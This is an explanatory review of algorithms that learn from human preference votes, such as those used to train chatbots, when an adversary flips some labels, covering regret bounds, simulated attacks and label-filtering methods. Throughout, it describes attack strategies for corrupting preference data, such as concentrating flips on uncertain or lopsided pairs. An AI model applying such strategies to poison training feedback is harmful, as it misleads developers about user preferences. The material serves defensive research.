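Di and colleagues also prove that for every algorithm there is a problem on which its regret is at least of order (d√T + dC)/κ, so no algorithm has a better worst case in general. To prove the part with C, they use a problem with d options, one with a reward of 1/4 and the others with a reward of zero. A comparison between two zero-reward options is already a coin toss. The adversary knows which option is the good one and replaces the answer with a coin toss the first C times that option appears.

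Each round shows two options, so after dC/4 rounds at most half of the options can have appeared C times. If the good one is among the rest, every answer about it so far was a coin toss and gave the learner no information. With d = 20 options and C = 50 corrupted answers, this phase lasts 250 rounds, and the learner loses half a point in every round that doesn't include the good option. To get the factor 1/κ, Di and colleagues make σ flatter and all rewards larger in proportion. The votes look the same, but the learner loses 1/κ times as many points with each mistake.

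The construction uses a straight line for σ, with slope κ even for evenly matched replies. The logistic function is steeper there, and the version of the algorithm that estimates local curvature, RCDB-S, exploits this. Its regret is

Õ(dB^1.5·√T + dBC/κ + d²B²(1/κ² + B/κ))

Unlike the term with √T, the term with C still contains 1/κ, because a strong adversary can save its flips for lopsided pairs, where the slope is close to κ. The last term doesn't grow with the number of rounds, but it can be very large. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with d = 5, no flips and reward gaps of up to 3, the bound for RCDB-S becomes the smaller of the two after roughly 80,000 rounds. With gaps of up to 6, this takes about 350 million rounds.

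### Earlier methods for a fixed list of options

Earlier work on flipped answers in dueling bandits, such as *Stochastic Dueling Bandits with Adversarial Corruption* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Patil, 2021), assumed a fixed list of K options and learned about each one separately. According to Di and colleagues, the adversary in that paper sees the outcomes of all possible pairs in a round and may change some of them, but only before the learner picks its pair. Saha and Gaillard (2022) later improved the bound considerably in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*. Their analysis uses a broader condition that covers runs with some corrupted answers as well as runs with none.

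In the table, Δᵢ is the margin over 50% with which the best option beats option i, and Δmin is the smallest such margin.

| Method | Options | What the adversary sees before acting | Order of the regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | fixed list of K | outcomes of all pairs, but not the learner's choice | K²C/Δmin + Σᵢ K²/Δᵢ² |
| Saha and Gaillard | fixed list of K | the same, according to Di and colleagues | C + Σᵢ 1/Δᵢ + √K |
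| RCDB | any number, with d known features | the chosen pair and its true answer | (d√T + dC)/κ |

With 32 options and a smallest margin of 0.1, the factor multiplying C is about 10,000 for Agarwal and colleagues, 1 for Saha and Gaillard, and d/κ for RCDB. RCDB is therefore not the obvious choice for a short, fixed list, though the rows aren't strictly comparable because they measure regret in different ways. RCDB handles a more dangerous adversary, and it can apply what it learns about one option to others that share its features. A chatbot needs this because it writes new replies to every prompt and may never show the same pair twice.

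### Simulations with four attacks

Di and colleagues tested RCDB only on synthetic data. Each option was a list of five numbers, all equal to 1/√5 or −1/√5, which gives 32 options. They drew the true weights θ* at random, scaled them to length 2, and generated votes from the Bradley–Terry model. Each run had 2,000 rounds, and the adversary could flip C = ⌈√T⌉ = 45 labels, or about 2% of them. They averaged the regret over ten runs for each of four attacks:

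- The *greedy* attack flips the first 45 labels.
- The *random* attack flips each label with a fixed probability until the budget runs out.
- The *adversarial* attack flips only labels that favor the better option, and leaves alone those that are already wrong by chance.
- The *misleading* attack picks one inferior option and makes it win every comparison it appears in.

The three baselines were MaxInP, CoLSTIM and MaxPairUCB, none of which protects against flipped labels. MaxPairUCB is the most informative baseline because it chooses pairs by the same rule as RCDB and differs mainly in having no weights. RCDB had the lowest regret under all four attacks. CoLSTIM came closest under the greedy and random attacks, but it was the method most affected by the misleading attack. The adversarial attack caused much higher regret in general, since the learner receives only wrong labels at the start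 of a run. Di and colleagues tuned the baselines separately for each attack but set RCDB's parameters from C alone.

In a second experiment, they used only the greedy attack and raised C from 20 to 200 in steps of 20. At C = 200, the first 200 votes, a tenth of the run, were all false. Regret grew roughly linearly with C, as the theory predicts, and RCDB's regret stayed below that of the baselines.

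The results support the weighting, but the experiments were limited. RCDB was given the exact number of flips, and the rewards were exactly linear in the features, as the theory assumes. None of the four attacks uses the uncertainty score, although an adversary who knew the algorithm could reserve its flips for the comparisons where they do the most damage. All four start flipping in the first round, which probably helps RCDB because early scores are high and early weights are low. With the settings from the theorem, α would be 0.37, and the first comparison between two opposite options would have a score of 4 and a weight of 0.09. The experiments didn't include RCDB-S.

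The simulations are also the only evidence about runs of this length, because the theorem's bound is larger than the largest possible regret. Over 2,000 rounds, regret can't exceed 16,000, even if the learner shows the worst option twice every round. With these settings and 95% confidence, the first term of the explicit bound in the proof is more than 700,000, and that term alone stays above the maximum possible regret for several million rounds.

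### Votes that arrive late

Users don't always vote at once, and a chatbot may have to pick many more pairs before a vote arrives. Oh extends the method to this case with the RCDP-UCB algorithm, which treats both missing and flipped votes as sources of error and uses the same kind of weight to limit both.

RCDP-UCB keeps two design matrices. The learner uses the first to set the weights and choose pairs, and adds each pair to it as soon as the pair is shown, before the vote arrives. The second includes only pairs whose votes have arrived. Since the weights come from the first matrix, an adversary can't change the weight of an existing comparison by holding back its vote.

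The threshold becomes α = √d/(C + D), where D measures the delay. If delays are random, D is their mean. If an adversary distributes a total delay of Λ rounds over the run, D is √Λ. The square root makes sense because, when m votes are outstanding at once, the newest has been missing for at least one round, the next for at least two, and so on, which makes the total delay at least about m²/2. A total delay of 10,000 rounds can therefore keep no more than about 140 votes outstanding at any time. The regret bound is Õ(d(√T + C + D)), so delays and flips again add rather than multiply. This matches a lower bound that Oh also proves, except for a factor of √d when an adversary controls the delays.

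RCDP-UCB also handles features that become known only after the choice, such as the temperature of a meal when it is delivered. It trains a small neural network to predict them, which adds a term to the regret bound that depends on how fast the network learns.

Oh's main experiments are also synthetic, with 10 options per round, 2,000 rounds, 10 runs, 25 flips, and either a mean delay of 100 rounds or a total delay of 10,000. Because C + D is 125 and C alone is 25, α is a fifth of what it would be without delays. RCDP-UCB had lower regret than RCDB and the same three unprotected baselines in both delay settings, both when all methods learned to predict the late features and in a simpler test without such features. The comparison with RCDB in the simpler test doesn't quite isolate the effect of the weights, although Oh presents the test that way, because RCDP-UCB also chooses pairs differently.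 It first takes the option with the highest estimated reward, then looks for a strong or uncertain challenger.

Three further tests used real datasets of telescope readings, satellite images and emails. In each round the program drew 30 items as options and counted an item with a higher class label as better. RCDP-UCB again had the lowest regret. The features are real, so their relation to the reward is only roughly linear, but the votes, flips and delays are still simulated.

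### Rare bad outcomes

Average reward can hide serious failures. Suppose eight out of ten conversations have a reward of 2 and the other two have a reward of −3. The average is 1, but the average over the worst 20% is −3. Ni and Lai design their algorithm, WSP-CVaR-RLHF, to maximize the second average, called the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR). In each episode the learner takes a sequence of actions and a person compares the result with a fixed reference only once, so the learner can't average out a false answer by repeating the question.

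Flips are more dangerous here because they can affect the estimated rewards of exactly the outcomes that count. If the learner cares about the worst fraction q, an error on one of those outcomes can have up to 1/q times its usual weight. The regret over K episodes is

Õ((d/κ)√(K/q) + dC/(κq))

plus smaller terms. For q = 0.2, the cost of ordinary learning rises by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, while the cost of flips rises by a factor of 5. Ordinary estimation errors spread over good and bad outcomes alike, but in the worst case the damage from flips falls entirely on the bad ones. With q = 1 the leading terms are the same as for RCDB.

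The experiment is a small artificial problem with nine possible policies, four final outcomes and two reward features. Ni and Lai did ten runs of 6,000 episodes, with q = 0.2 and 20 flips, under attacks modeled on those of Di and colleagues. They compared their method with a version that sets every weight to 1 and compensates with a larger confidence radius. When the learner knew the probabilities of the outcomes, the weighted method's average regret was 2,603 to 2,700, depending on the attack, compared with 5,367 to 5,505 for the unweighted one. The weighted method also had lower regret in all ten paired runs under every attack. When the learner had to learn the probabilities too, average regret was 3,559 to 3,630 for the weighted method and 5,943 to 6,026 for the unweighted one. Both methods' confidence sets contained the true weights throughout.

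A third method ignored flips, using full weights and making no allowance for them, and its regret was sometimes lower than that of the weighted method. But its confidence sets were unreliable. With known probabilities, they contained the true weights throughout in only 80% of runs with 60 flips, and in none with 80. Allowing for flips makes a learner explore more, and here the extra exploration could add more regret than the flips themselves, which made up little more than 1% of the labels even at 80. The halved regret is therefore an improvement over another method that keeps the guarantee. It doesn't show that weighting always beats ignoring flips, although RCDB did beat the unprotected baselines in its own simulations. A developer who expects few false votes and only wants a good average result might do better without the weights, but one who relies on the confidence sets, for example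 to decide when the chatbot has enough data, would need the protection.

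## Does high uncertainty mean that a label is false?

High uncertainty does not mean that a label is false. The uncertainty score depends on the pair the learner shows and the pairs it has shown before, so the score is the same whether the answer is honest or flipped. False labels may still be more common among uncertain comparisons, but only if something else causes this, such as the timing of an attack.

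In Ni and Lai's model, a label's weight cannot depend on whether that label is false, because the learner fixes the weight before the true answer exists and the adversary decides last whether to flip that answer. Oh likewise describes the weights as determined "a priori", when the learner picks the pair. Ni and Lai do, however, let the adversary react to the weight. An attacker who knows the algorithm could flip mostly low-weight labels or mostly full-weight ones, and the weights would look the same in both cases.

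The proofs need this order because honest votes vary by chance, and the variation averages out only if the weight doesn't depend on which way the vote went. If 60% of people prefer reply A to reply B, such a weight keeps the ratio at 60 to 40. But if the learner halved the weight of every vote for B because such votes are less likely, 100 votes would count as 60 for A and 20 for B, and the learner would estimate that 75% of people prefer A.

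### What "untrustworthy" refers to

Di and colleagues describe their weights in stronger terms, writing that they make the learner more skeptical of potentially "untrustworthy" feedback and let it focus on feedback that is "more likely to be genuine". Oh similarly writes in the introduction that observations get less weight if they "appear unreliable" because of a long delay or possible corruption. Taken literally, both descriptions mean that the weights detect unreliable feedback.

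A high uncertainty score means that the learner's own estimate is unreliable for that kind of pair, not that the person answering is unreliable. The variance that Di and colleagues use to motivate the weights measures how far one more label could move the prediction, and it has no term for the probability that the label was flipped.

A vote can get a low weight even when nearly all the labels are genuine. If the adversary can flip at most 50 of 2,000 labels, at least 97.5% of them are genuine. Yet in the running example, a budget of 50 gives a vote on the brevity pair a weight of only 0.06. With a budget of zero, Ni and Lai set every weight to 1. The same vote can therefore count in full or hardly at all, depending on the corruption budget that the developer chose before the run.

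High uncertainty would be evidence that a label is false if attackers concentrated their flips on uncertain pairs. An attacker who knows the algorithm might do this, because flips have the most influence there, even with the cap. But this is a guess about the attacker's strategy, and careless users have no reason to target uncertain pairs.

### How many flips would the weights catch?

Imagine a run of 2,000 comparisons in which the learner reduces the weight of 200, and 100 labels are false. A developer who treats every reduced weight as a flag could get any of these results:

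| Where the 100 false labels fall | False labels among the 200 flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | about 10 | 5% | 10% |
| All in the early rounds, while everything is uncertain | 100 | 50% | 100% |
| Only on well-explored comparisons | 0 | 0% | 0% |

With random flips, the precision equals the share of false labels in the whole run, so the developer could do as well by picking 200 comparisons at random. With the early attack, the precision reaches its maximum of 50%, because the learner flags 200 comparisons and only 100 labels are false. But the learner would have flagged the same 200 comparisons if everyone had answered honestly.

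The influence cap holds in every row. When the attacker flips only well-explored comparisons, each flip adds less to the error than the cap allows, because those comparisons have scores below α. The weights can therefore limit the error from false labels without detecting any of them.

There can also be far more than 200 flags. In the simulation by Di and colleagues, the settings from their theorem would make the exploration bonus so large that the learner would keep showing the most uncertain pairs. By a rough calculation, the weights would start at 0.09 and reach only about 0.6 after 2,000 votes. Every vote would be flagged, so recall would be 100% and precision would be about 2%, the share of flipped labels in the run.

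### Discounting the answers the learner asked for

In these algorithms, a high uncertainty score makes the learner more likely to show a pair, but then makes it give the answer less weight.

Giving uncertain votes less weight limits how far any single answer can move the learner's estimate, but the learner can still gain more from asking about uncertain pairs. In the running example with α = 0.5, a vote on the accuracy pair raises the matrix entry for accuracy from 10 to 10.25, a gain of 2.5%. A vote on the brevity pair, at half weight, raises the entry for brevity from 1 to 1.125, a gain of 12.5%. The relative gain from asking about brevity is therefore five times as large. At full weight it would be 25%, or ten times as large.

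This weighting slows learning about anything new, even when every user is honest. Suppose the chatbot starts to answer some questions with a table, and no past comparison covers that format. If such a pair has the same score as the brevity pair and the developer has allowed for 50 flips, each early vote on the new format counts for about 6% of a normal vote.

Labels on uncertain comparisons are also the most useful for the learner. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, trained an ensemble of five preference models and tested it on 37,614 comparisons from new prompts, using a language model's choices as the truth. The ensemble's average prediction was right 92.0% of the time in the tenth of comparisons where the five models disagreed least, and 59.4% of the time in the tenth where they disagreed most. The researchers want people to label the comparisons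 with high disagreement, and they trained two language models to generate more of them. Of the pairs these models generated, 9.6% combined high disagreement with a wrong prediction, compared with 4.4% before training. A learner that gives less weight to labels on high-disagreement comparisons corrects its mistakes more slowly.

Developers can't easily avoid this drawback by assuming that the attacker can flip only a few votes, because the guarantee no longer holds if the attacker flips more. Di and colleagues cite a proof by He and colleagues that no algorithm can have both near-optimal regret without an attacker and protection against a strong adversary that flips many more than √T votes, where T is the total number of votes. For 2,000 votes, √T is about 45.

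Oh also warns practitioners to calibrate these methods so that they don't filter out "legitimate minority feedback" as adversarial noise. The weight doesn't penalize minority opinions as such, since a vote for the less popular reply on a familiar pair counts as much as any other. The risk is greater for people whose questions are rare, such as those who write in a language few other users speak. If the features reflect the language, their comparisons will have high uncertainty scores for longer, and the learner will discount their votes whichever reply they choose. "Filter out" slightly overstates this, because the weight never reaches zero and rises as similar comparisons accumulate.

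### What direct measurements show

The papers on these algorithms don't measure how well they detect flipped labels. Di et al. and Oh report regret, and Ni and Lai report both regret and how often the confidence set contained the true weights. All of them flipped the labels themselves, so they could have counted how many flipped labels received a reduced weight, but they didn't need that count to test their theorems. No published study seems to report the precision, recall or ranking accuracy of the score √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ) as a detector of flipped preferences in an online run.

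The closest measurement comes from a fixed dataset. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic-HH for each of two experiments. They reversed 6.56% of the labels in one experiment to favor the longer reply, and 4.17% in the other to favor the more flattering one. They then trained a reward model with eight billion parameters on the altered data and tried several ways of ranking the comparisons by how suspect their labels seemed.

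Two of these rankings use a form of uncertainty. *Entropy* is highest when the model gives both replies an equal chance of winning. The *Mahalanobis distance* has the same algebraic form as the uncertainty score, but it measures how far the network's internal description of a comparison is from the average of a separate, trusted set. A third ranking, by *influence*, uses the label, unlike the other two, and estimates whether that label makes the model worse at predicting the trusted set.

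The table gives the AUC, which is the probability that a ranking places a random flipped comparison above a random unflipped one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Ranking | AUC, length flips | AUC, flattery flips | Unflipped labels flagged when catching 80% of length flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.576 | 0.560 | 72% |
| Entropy | 0.589 | 0.533 | 67% |
| Influence | 0.800 | 0.711 | 34% |

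A developer using the Mahalanobis distance would have to flag about 10,900 of the 15,000 comparisons to catch 80% of the 984 length flips. About 7% of the flags would be correct, hardly more than the 6.6% expected from random flagging.

Even this small advantage may overstate how well uncertainty detects flipped labels. Min and colleagues chose the best of 32 network layers for the distance, and they placed the preferred reply first in the description, so the distance isn't entirely independent of the label. In the length experiment, they also reversed only labels that had favored the shorter reply, and such pairs may simply be harder for the model.

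Scott, Luo and Ho (2026) ran a cleaner test on images in *Different Corruptions, Different Signals*. They simulated federated learning, in which several data owners train one shared model without pooling their data, and gave some of the ten owners random wrong labels on 20% to 60% of their images. Four measures of uncertainty, none of which uses the supplied label, distinguished mislabeled images from correctly labeled ones no better than chance, with AUCs of 0.49 to 0.50. The loss, which measures how improbable the supplied label is under the model, reached an AUC of 0.85 on pictures of animals and vehicles and 0.95 on house numbers.

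When the researchers added noise to the images instead of changing the labels, the best uncertainty measure reached 0.67 and 0.66. Uncertainty therefore helped detect unusual inputs but not false labels, even though the false labels lowered the model's accuracy by up to 39 percentage points and the noise barely changed it. These results may not apply to preferences, because a comparison has only one wrong answer. Random errors on these images are spread over nine wrong classes, which helps the model stay confident in the right one.

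Scott and colleagues also found that averaging the scores for each data owner can make uncertainty seem better at detecting false labels than it is. One measure appeared to pick out the owners with false house-number labels, with an AUC of 0.73, but the same groups of owners already differed before any corruption, with AUCs between 0.45 and 0.66 depending on the measure. A chatbot developer who ranked users by their average uncertainty would probably have the same problem and flag people for asking unusual questions, which is close to what Oh warns about.

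Methods that use the labels can be much better at detecting false preference labels. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also treats any weight below 1 as a flag, but it sets its weights after the labels arrive. In simulations that flipped only clear-cut comparisons, it caught 70% to 98% of the flips with a precision of 83% to 94%, and both figures rose as the flipped comparisons became more clear-cut. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates a flip probability for each comparison and reached an AUC of 0.731 with 20% of the labels flipped.

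Uncertainty is better at predicting the model's own mistakes than at detecting false labels. In the experiment by Formenti and colleagues, disagreement among the five models ranked the ensemble's errors above its correct predictions with an AUC of 0.670. A label that contradicts the model can therefore be less suspicious when uncertainty is high. Suppose someone flipped 5% of the labels in their test at random. The ensemble was wrong 8% of the time where the models disagreed least and 40.6% of the time where they disagreed most, so about 38% of the labels that contradicted it would be false in the first group, compared with only about 7% in the second.

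## Can the answer itself show that it is false?

An answer can be evidence that it is false, but only if the learner had good reason to predict the opposite answer. Bayes' rule gives the strength of that evidence.

### The flip probability

Suppose errors reverse each true answer with the same probability ε. The learner predicts with probability p that reply A will win, and then receives a label in favor of reply B. Either the true answer favored A and an error reversed it, which has probability εp, or B really won and the label is correct, which has probability (1 − ε)(1 − p). The flip probability is the first case as a share of both:

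P(flip | label) = εp / (εp + (1 − ε)(1 − p))

With ε = 0.1, the probability that an upset against p = 0.95 is a false label is 0.095/(0.095 + 0.045) = 0.68, so the label is probably false. For an upset against p = 0.6, the probability is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.36) = 0.14, only slightly above the 0.1 for any label. With ε = 0.05 and p = 0.6, it is 0.07, which matches the 7% precision of the detector that knew the true rewards.

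The label is more likely false than true only if p is greater than 1 − ε, so the rarer flips are, the higher p has to be. If only 1% of labels are false, a label that contradicts a prediction with p = 0.95 has just a 0.16 probability of being false. To judge whether a label is false, the learner therefore needs an estimate of ε as well as the surprise, which is usually measured as −ln(1 − p).

*Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) shows one way to get it. If an option has probability p of winning an honest comparison, flips change its share of the recorded labels to

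q = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

The method fits the rewards, freezes them, and then estimates ε on held-out comparisons. It also re-estimates the scale of the rewards at this stage, because an overconfident model would make ordinary upsets look like flips. Most of the evidence about ε comes from lopsided pairs. With 10% flips, a reply that everyone prefers gets only 90% of the votes. A reply that 60% prefer gets 58%, which is also what it would get with no flips and a reward gap of 0.32 instead of 0.4.

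The learner can identify the flip rate ε only by assuming that it is below one half, meaning that most labels are true. A flip rate of 0.9 with every preference reversed would give all labels the same probabilities as a flip rate of 0.1. Using a single ε is a further simplification, and *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead lets the flip probability depend on the content of the pair.

### How far to trust a surprise

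The calculation so far takes p as known. A prediction of 0.95 corresponds to a reward gap of 2.94, but that gap may be only the center of the learner's posterior. If the posterior variance is 4, a gap of 1 or 5 is also quite plausible, and the learner has to average the win probability over all plausible gaps. The average is below 0.95 because raising the gap by 2 adds only 4 percentage points to the win probability, while lowering it by 2 subtracts 23.

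A common approximation for a posterior with mean m and variance v is σ(m/√(1 + πv/8)). Here it gives an average of about 0.86 and a flip probability of about 0.41. (Exact integration gives 0.87 and 0.42.) The same upset is now more likely true than false. The table uses ε = 0.1 and a central estimate of 2.94 throughout:

| Posterior variance of the reward gap | Average win probability | Flip probability after an upset |
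|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| 16 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

As the variance grows, the average approaches 0.5 and the flip probability approaches ε. If the learner knows nothing about a pair, the label gives no evidence about whether it is false. A surprising label is therefore weaker evidence of a flip when the learner is more uncertain about the pair.

An upset is thus less suspicious on an unfamiliar pair than on a familiar one. This is consistent with the unfamiliar pair's lower uncertainty weight, because the weight doesn't estimate whether the label is false.

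### The most that one answer can reveal

Better knowledge of the rewards helps only up to a point. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* includes a proof of the limit. Suppose a detector knows the true reward gap d and has to decide from one label whether it was flipped, with both possibilities equally likely beforehand. Its lowest possible error rate is

1/(1 + e^|d|)

For a gap of 0.4 this is 40%, not much better than a coin toss, and for a gap of 3 it is 4.7%. To find every flip among n comparisons without a mistake, a detector needs gaps of about ln n. With 10,000 comparisons that is a gap of 9.2, where the weaker reply would win about one honest vote in 10,000, and few pairs of chatbot replies can be that lopsided.

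When two options are close in quality, a flipped label looks exactly like a real choice of the slightly worse one. Such flips make people seem less decisive than they are, which biases estimates of the reward gaps. They do less harm to the ranking, which depends mostly on pairs with a clear winner.

### Weaken, drop, reverse or ask again

Once a label looks suspicious, the learner can reduce its influence, leave it out, reverse it, or collect another answer. In the equation for θ, a label with predicted probability s pushes the estimated reward gap in its own direction with strength 1 − s. The table shows this push for different values of s, with ε = 0.1 in the second row. A negative number means a push against the label.

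| Treatment | Predicted probability 40% | 5% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fit | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.999 |
| Weakened according to the flip probability | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.008 |
| Dropped | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversed | −0.40 | −0.05 | −0.001 |

An ordinary fit reacts most strongly to the labels that are most likely to be false, and the second row corrects this. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) computes the probability w that each label is correct, which is one minus the flip probability, using a separate ε for each annotator. It then trains on the label with weight w and on its reverse with weight 1 − w. Early in training, when all predictions are near 50%, w is about 1 − ε for every label from the same annotator, so the method can't yet distinguish between those labels. On fixed datasets, it raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a standard chatbot benchmark, by up to 7 percentage points.

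Cao and colleagues write that w approaches 0 for false labels, which turns training toward the true preference. By their formulas, this happens only for annotators who are wrong more than half the time. The net pull toward the given label is w − s, which is positive whenever the annotator's error rate ε is below one half, so for these annotators the method weakens suspicious labels but never reverses them.

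When the learner is confident, reversing a label has little immediate effect, because the reversed label is what the learner already predicted. Reversing any single label therefore gains little over dropping it. But when the learner is wrong, reversal is the only one of these treatments that pushes the estimate further in the wrong direction.

Evidence on whether reversal is worth the risk is mixed. *PLC-DPO* treats each label as a blend of three cases: correct, flipped, or a tie that should have little effect either way. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO instead derives the reward by comparing the chatbot's probability of writing a reply with that of the model it started from. On a dataset with no added flips, the full method won 59.0% of comparisons with ordinary DPO. A version that only reduced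 weights won 53.4%, and one that could treat labels as correct or tied but not as flipped won 51.6%. These are averages over the four test sets where the trend was clearest, so they probably overstate the benefit of reversal. Yeh and Li, by contrast, found that reversing labels badly damaged a chatbot trained on safety judgements.

A second person's answer to the same question helps when the learner is unsure about the pair. In the upset with a posterior variance of 4, the first label has a flip probability of 0.42. If a second person, whose answer has an independent 10% chance of being flipped, also chooses the underdog, that probability drops to 0.23, because the learner was probably wrong about the pair. If the second person chooses the favorite, it rises to 0.51. With a posterior variance of zero, the flip probability would stay at 0.68 either way, because the second answer is evidence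 only about the rewards, which the learner would already know. In that case only the first voter could help, by confirming or correcting the answer.

### Thresholds on surprise

The best-known method for online learning comes from robotics, where a person compares two short clips of a simulated robot's behavior. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, added a filter to an existing method called PEBBLE, which has no protection against false labels. Each time RIME trains the reward model, it sorts the labels by surprise:

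1. It keeps labels whose surprise is below a lower threshold.
2. It reverses labels whose surprise is above 3 ln 10, or 6.9, which means that the model gave them a probability of less than one in 1,000.
3. It leaves out the labels in between, though they can return later if the model's prediction changes.

The upper threshold is cautious. With 10% flips and accurate predictions, a label at that threshold has a flip probability of 99%.

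The lower threshold follows from assuming that the surprise of every correct label is at most ρ. The model then gives the correct label a probability of at least e^(−ρ), so a flipped label has a probability of at most 1 − e^(−ρ). Its surprise is therefore at least about −ln ρ + ρ/2. If ρ is 0.1, the threshold is 2.35, and the filter would keep only labels with a predicted probability above 9.5%.

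RIME then raises the threshold by a multiple of the standard deviation of all the surprises, and the multiple falls from 3 to 1 during training. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the filter would keep labels with a predicted probability of at least 2.1% at the start and 5.8% later. This roughly allows for uncertainty, but by the same amount for every pair, whereas a threshold based on posterior variance would be higher for unfamiliar pairs.

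The argument also assumes that honest people never produce an upset, which contradicts the Bradley–Terry model. The main experiments satisfy this assumption because a program always chose the clip with the higher true reward, and some of its answers were then flipped at random. False answers are therefore much easier to detect in these experiments than among chatbot users.

RIME worked well under these conditions. With 30% of answers flipped, a simulated robot arm trained with RIME succeeded in pressing a button in 80% of attempts, compared with 22% for PEBBLE. On a hammering task the figures were 58.5% and 8.6%. A simpler filter that drops a share of the most surprising answers, without reversing any, reached 74% on the button task and 38% on the hammering task, so dropping answers accounts for much of the improvement. Filtering also means that training needs more answers. At 30% flips,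 RIME's success on the button task was 39% with 10,000 answers and 80% with 20,000.

Cheng and colleagues also tested RIME with human feedback. Five students with no knowledge of robotics compared clips of a one-legged robot learning to backflip. Nearly 40% of their answers disagreed with a reward function written by experts, though some of this may reflect different ideas of a good backflip. From 100 answers, the robot learned to do consecutive backflips with RIME, which clearly outperformed PEBBLE.

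Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Preference VLM*, use the middle band differently. Their method, PrefVLM, gets most of its labels from a vision-language model, which judges how well images of the robot match a written description of the task. PrefVLM keeps labels with low surprise and reverses those with very high surprise, using thresholds like RIME's. It sends a random sample of those in between to a person, whose answers also help retrain the vision-language model. On five tasks with a robot arm, PrefVLM with 1,000 human labels did as well as PEBBLE with 2,000. A version that asked people about randomly chosen pairs did worse. Ghosh and colleagues don't report the error rate of the machine labels, so the result shows how much human effort the method saves but not how many wrong labels it tolerates. PrefVLM also doesn't ask a person about the labels it reverses, where a mistake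 by the reward model would do the most harm.

A filter that relies on one model selects labels that agree with that model's mistakes. To address this, *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) trains three reward models from different random starting points. Each model ranks the labels in a batch by the probability it assigns them and passes the most probable 60% to the next model, with the last passing to the first. No model trains on its own selection, and none reverses labels. On the hammering task with 40% of labels flipped, passing selections between models worked better than letting each model select its own labels, which worked better than no filter.

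At that flip rate, about 80% of the selected labels were correct. Out of 100 labels, 60 of them true, the filter would therefore keep 48 true and 12 false labels, and drop 12 true and 28 false ones. If dropping a label counts as flagging it, precision and recall are both about 70%, compared with 40% for random dropping. At a flip rate of 20%, the filter would still drop 40 labels, but only 20 would be false, so its precision could not exceed 50%. Huang and colleagues therefore suggest setting the share of labels it keeps to match the expected proportion of true labels.

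On the button task with 40% flips, PEBBLE failed completely, and the three-model filter succeeded in about 40% of attempts. Adding one expert demonstration to the filter raised this to about 90%, though the demonstration alone was not enough. Huang and colleagues also used labels from Gemini 1.5 Flash, Google's vision-language model. On a drawer-opening task, 36.4% of these labels were wrong, and TREND with a demonstration still succeeded about 90% of the time. On two other tasks the error rate reached 50%, which meant the labels carried no information about the true preference, and the method performed poorly.

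All three methods work online, but the experiments that added artificial errors flipped answers at random. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) found that learning without protection against noise often did better than a leading noise-robust method when errors depended on what the clips showed.

### A separate term for every comparison

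Instead of sorting labels into groups, the learner can estimate how wrong each one is while it fits the rewards. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give each comparison its own outlier term δ. In their method, R3M, the probability of the received label is

σ(Δ + δ)

where Δ is the reward gap in favor of that label. A positive δ explains a surprising label without changing the rewards. Since the learner could explain every label this way, it pays a penalty of λ|δ| for each term. For a given gap, the best value is

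δ = max{ln(1/λ − 1) − Δ, 0}

The formula raises the predicted probability of a surprising label to 1 − λ, so the label's influence on the rewards cannot exceed λ. With λ = 0.5, every label with a predicted probability below 50% gets a positive term and an influence of 0.5, whether that probability was 40% or 0.1%. R3M therefore limits the influence of surprising labels, but it doesn't give the most surprising ones less influence than the others.

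Bukharin and colleagues tested R3M on simulated robots, repeatedly collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model, so the method can work online. In one test, they flattened the Bradley–Terry probabilities until a reward gap of 3 gave the better clip a 73% chance of winning instead of 95%. With R3M, the three robots achieved 89%, 66% and 65% of the return they would have had with the true reward, compared with 79%, 53% and 36% with an ordinary fit. Most errors in this test occurred when the worse clip won a fairly close comparison by chance, so the results provide little evidence about detecting deliberate flips. Comparisons with a positive δ did contain a much higher share of wrong labels than the others.

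They also combined R3M with DPO on fixed datasets. With the original labels, the combination's win rate against the starting model was 64.1% for dialogue and 62.1% for summaries, compared with 59.9% and 57.7% for ordinary DPO. The combination still did better than ordinary DPO when they flipped 10% or 20% of the labels at random.

R3M's theoretical guarantee requires the number of outliers to grow more slowly than the number of comparisons, so it doesn't cover a constant flip rate of 10%. It also sets λ to 1/n in a loss averaged over n comparisons. At that value, raising any δ above zero always increases the penalty by more than it reduces the rest of the loss, so every δ is zero and R3M becomes an ordinary fit. The theorem shows that a small number of outliers does limited harm, but not that R3M can find them.

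*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, published in October 2026, replaces the outlier term with a reliability weight w between 0 and 1. The method, RW-DPO, works on fixed datasets. If the model gives the received label a probability of s, then m = 2s − 1 measures how strongly the two agree, from −1 to 1. The likelihood of the label is

½ + (w − ½)m

This is the same as ws + (1 − w)(1 − s), so w is the probability that the label passes on the true preference rather than its opposite. For a label with s = 5%, different weights have these effects:

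| Weight | Treatment of the label | Pull |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | trusted in full | 0.95 |
| 0.75 | weakened | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | ignored | 0 |
| 0.25 | partly reversed | −0.03 |
| 0 | fully reversed | −0.05 |

RW-DPO starts with ordinary DPO, with all weights set to 1, then alternates between updating the weights with a formula and training the chatbot with them. A penalty on −ln w keeps each label's weight w at exactly 1 when the model agrees with the label or contradicts it only mildly. The penalty stops growing beyond a certain point, so it stays finite even if w falls to 0. A model's reward gaps tend to grow during training, so a fixed cutoff would flag more and more labels. To prevent this, the method measures each gap relative to the typical spread.

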